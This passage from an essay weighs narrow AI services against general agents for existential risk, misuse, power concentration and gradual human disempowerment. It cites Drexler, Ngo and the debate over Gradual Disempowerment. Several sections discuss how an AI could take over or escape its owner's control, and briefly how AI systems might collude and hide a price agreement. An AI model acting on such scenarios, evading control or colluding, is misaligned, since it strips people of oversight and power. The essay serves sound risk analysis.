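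Ngo doubts that services could compete with unified agents, but he thinks services are significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) than agents that pursue unbounded goals. He expects such agents to overtake services eventually because they would be more efficient internally and would work harder at improving themselves, which would also make them harder to stop.

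He concludes, with less confidence than he has in his other claims, that safety researchers should concentrate on the agents. Reducing a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by reducing a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths. So even someone who prefers a world of narrow AI might reasonably work on the dangers of general AI.

Other AI systems could also resist a takeover. Drexler distinguishes a supercapability, an ability that is enormous by today's standards, from a "superpower", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. If twenty organisations have equally supercapable hacking systems, none of those systems has a superpower.

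Drexler suggests that people use superhuman services to prepare defences before dangerous agents appear. Teams of AI systems would simulate attacks, with the rules favouring the attackers, and design security that could withstand them. Governments would then install these defences and monitor anyone who might be able to overcome them. This could work, but it would require a lot of surveillance, enough time to prepare, and agreement between governments about who should control the defences.

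*The Bullseye Framework* similarly argues that gains from specialisation make it extremely unlikely that a single agent could take control of the world. But a general AI might outperform even the most specialised humans at everything. The argument is much stronger if the AI's opponents have superhuman specialists.

### Misuse of a single ability

A narrow system is limited in what it can do by itself, but a malicious user can supply the abilities it lacks. For example, a system that designs viruses does not need to plan or understand politics if its user can do both.

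A narrow system may be easier to misuse in one respect. A general AI that had seen a user's other requests might recognise that they were planning an attack and refuse to help, whereas a system that only designs proteins would have much less evidence of the user's intent. But a general AI that did help would be more dangerous, because it could guide an amateur through every other step of the attack.

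Spreading an ability among many owners makes misuse more likely. Suppose that each owner of a pathogen-design system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of misusing it or letting a criminal steal it, and that these risks are independent. With *n* owners, the chance of at least one such event in *t* years is

1 – 0.999^(*nt*).

Over thirty years, this comes to about 3 percent with one owner and 45 percent with twenty. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who wants many owners for most AI systems might want very few for this one.

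Defenders can use superhuman abilities too, and they have better prospects against hacking than against disease. A system that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's makers repair it, and they can send the repair to millions of computers within hours. A vaccine or treatment for a new virus would take much longer to manufacture and distribute. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, although such proofs do not stop an employee from giving away a password.

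### Services that harm the people who like them

Drexler also expects AI services to cause harm without criminals or rebellious machines. Some services would be disruptive, since a service that helps one person can threaten another's job, business or privacy. Better engineering would not resolve these conflicts, because both people may have legitimate interests. Other services would be addictive. His examples from 2019 include games that AI had made harder to stop playing and messages designed to appeal to people whether or not they were true. He thinks advanced systems will have enormous scope to "please the people they harm".

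Narrow AI is well suited to holding people's attention. The developer of a system that chooses videos can measure within seconds whether someone keeps watching, and so gets nearly as much automatic feedback as the developer of a chess program. Measuring whether a system has improved viewers' lives might take years. Addictive services could therefore become superhuman before most helpful ones.

So far, there is better evidence that recommendation algorithms hold people's attention than that they change their politics. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes barely changed. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that these algorithms have already radicalised political debate, shifted election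 results and weakened trust in institutions. The evidence is more mixed than this claim suggests, although a three-month experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years.

### How narrow systems could spread or concentrate power

If one company has the best medical system, another the best legal system and a third the best financial system, none can easily dominate the others. Drexler suggests that governments could divide complementary abilities among institutions so that each depended on the rest. Such a division would be much harder with general AI, since whoever owned the best system would lead in almost every field.

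Some domains matter more than others. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* notes that a fairly narrow AI that only searched for useful arrangements of atoms could transform the world. Its owner might be able to make materials and weapons that nobody else could. A system that was superhuman only at AI research could be just as decisive, because its owner could use it to build the best specialist AI in every other domain. Drexler accepts that rapid progress with private tools could open wide gaps between competitors.

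The owner of the orchestrator could also become powerful without owning a single specialist. Suppose clients spend $1 billion a year on each of twenty specialists, and 90 percent of this business goes through one orchestrator that keeps 30 percent of what it handles. The orchestrator earns

20 × $1 billion × 0.9 × 0.3 = $5.4 billion,

while each specialist keeps $730 million. It could also send clients to whichever health adviser paid it most. A rule that let clients move their records to a competing orchestrator would weaken this hold, as long as there was a competitor.

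Economic power can become political power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible loop in which the owners of AI gain political influence, and resources are then allocated with less and less regard for everyone else. This is less of a danger with twenty owners than with one, but the twenty could still agree to lobby against taxes on AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power. The economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, the dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely. For example, a company that has replaced many of its workers with AI may lobby for laws that favor automation,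 and those laws may help it replace more.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". States that educated their people and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies.

A government could stop depending on its people even without general AI. If it collected most of its revenue from automated companies and used separate specialist systems for policing and defence, it would no longer need prosperous taxpayers or willing soldiers. People would keep some bargaining power while there were important jobs that no specialist system could do, including combining work from different domains. They would lose most of it if the specialist systems together could do the same range of work as a general one.

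*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to human shareholders, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The essay considers it more likely that a small group of people becomes extremely powerful, or that AI systems fail to do what people intend. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

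The point about ownership is even stronger in a world of narrow AI, since a system that reads scans has no use for money, but the point about truthful advisers is weaker. An AI financial adviser could correctly tell a client to invest in automated companies without considering what happens to democracy when everyone does so. Noticing that danger requires connecting economics, politics and culture, which a general AI could do better than separate specialists.

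In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic doubts the scenario is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what they intend, and worries more about people using AI to seize power. Another participant replies that an AI that satisfies people's wishes may not make them wiser. Someone who prefers not to think about the long term could get what they asked for and still end up badly off.

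Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. The state bans on AI therapists are a small example of resistance. Narrow systems may provoke more resistance at first than general AI would, because each one threatens an identifiable profession with an association to defend it. But if the systems arrive one at a time, translators may have lost before lawyers see a reason to join them.

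*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet that definition. A country that relied on an AI system to run its power grid could still vote to replace it, if elections worked and engineers knew how to run the grid without it.

The critics are probably right that power would end up with a few people more often than with nobody. That may be little comfort to someone who owns no shares. It does change the remedy, because wider ownership and competition law can limit the power of human owners but would do little against a general AI that had escaped its owner's control.

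### What people would lose without general AI

*Keep the Future Human* argues that controllable AI tools could provide almost everything people want from general AI, and *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* argues for shifting development towards powerful narrow systems. Google DeepMind has built two of the best examples. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, including most of those known to science. Its specialised weather model predicts the paths of hurricanes more accurately than conventional models do, which can give a hospital more time to evacuate.

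The main counterexamples come from mathematics, where mathematicians used general-purpose models in 2026 to prove conjectures that had been open for decades. General-purpose models did this first, but that doesn't show that a mathematical system has to be general. Mathematics suits specialised systems unusually well, because software can check every step of a proof. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. General-purpose models reached gold a year later. They may have overtaken the specialised systems because broad training improves reasoning, because companies spent far more on them, or both. If broad training was the main reason, people in a world with only narrow AI might have waited much longer for the 2026 proofs.

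Narrow systems would probably fall furthest behind general AI on problems where nobody knows which fields are relevant. An unexplained kidney disease has killed thousands of farm workers in Central America. Researchers suspect heat and dehydration, and some also suspect pesticides. Pay may matter too, since workers paid by the amount of sugar cane they cut have a reason to skip breaks. A medical system's analysis might not include how the workers were paid. Researchers with several specialist systems could still make the connection, but they would have to think of it themselves.

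The difference would be smaller for many practical benefits. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. If narrow systems cut the laboratory work to one year, the drug would arrive after seven years, compared with just over six if general AI cut that work to one month. Neither kind of AI can make patients' bodies respond faster, although better predictions might allow shorter trials.

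AI research involves less waiting of this kind. If AI systems do a share *f* of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes

1 / (1 – *f*)

times as fast. At 90 percent this is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred. A general AI that could also choose the experiments and interpret surprising results might therefore speed up research far more than specialists that did everything else. But a specialist in AI research could learn those tasks too, so a narrow world would not necessarily stay slow, or stay narrow.

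### Tracing and reversing mistakes

When a specialist AI makes a mistake within its domain, its developer knows which system to check. If the health adviser misreads a laboratory result, the developer can restore the previous version while the law and money advisers keep working. Withdrawing a general AI could interrupt medicine, banking and the courts on the same day, so its owner and the government would be slower to do it.

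Mistakes between domains are harder to trace to one company in a world of narrow AIs. If the health adviser predicts dialysis "next year" and the money adviser takes this to mean January, each company can blame the other. A general AI would be less likely to make this mistake, but if it did, an investigator might not be able to tell how it had reached its decision, whereas messages between specialists leave a record.

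Narrow and general systems can both learn from the mistakes of many copies. Drexler points out that if developers correct an error as soon as one of *N* copies makes it, the chance that any particular copy will ever make it is at most 1/*N*. But the correction has to be prompt. If an error affects 100 clients a day and takes ten days to find and fix, it affects 1,000 clients, some of whom may already have had an operation or sold a house.

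### Narrow systems or just many systems

Several general AIs could provide many of the benefits that people attribute to narrow ones. They could compete on price and check one another's answers, and a client could switch if one failed. They could also work together to stop one that tried to take control, unless it was too far ahead or they helped it. Drexler's case for using diverse AI systems to check one another requires many capable systems, which need not be narrow.

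The dangers of interaction also come mainly from the number of AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems becoming part of society, with no single agent or event responsible. General AIs could start a bank run or raise prices together as easily as narrow ones could. They might be better at foreseeing the harm, but also better at hiding an agreement on prices.

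Narrowness itself makes three main differences. A specialist without broad planning ability is poorly suited to seizing control, a faulty one can fail without disrupting every other domain, and people or an orchestrator have to connect the domains. Having to connect them slows some discoveries and makes some dangers harder to notice. It also gives people more chances to intervene, although they would lose many of these if they handed the job to a capable orchestrator.

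Many narrow systems could still have few owners. One company could own a thousand of them, each superhuman in its domain. Such a company would pose less risk of an AI takeover than a company with one general AI, but its directors might have nearly as much power.
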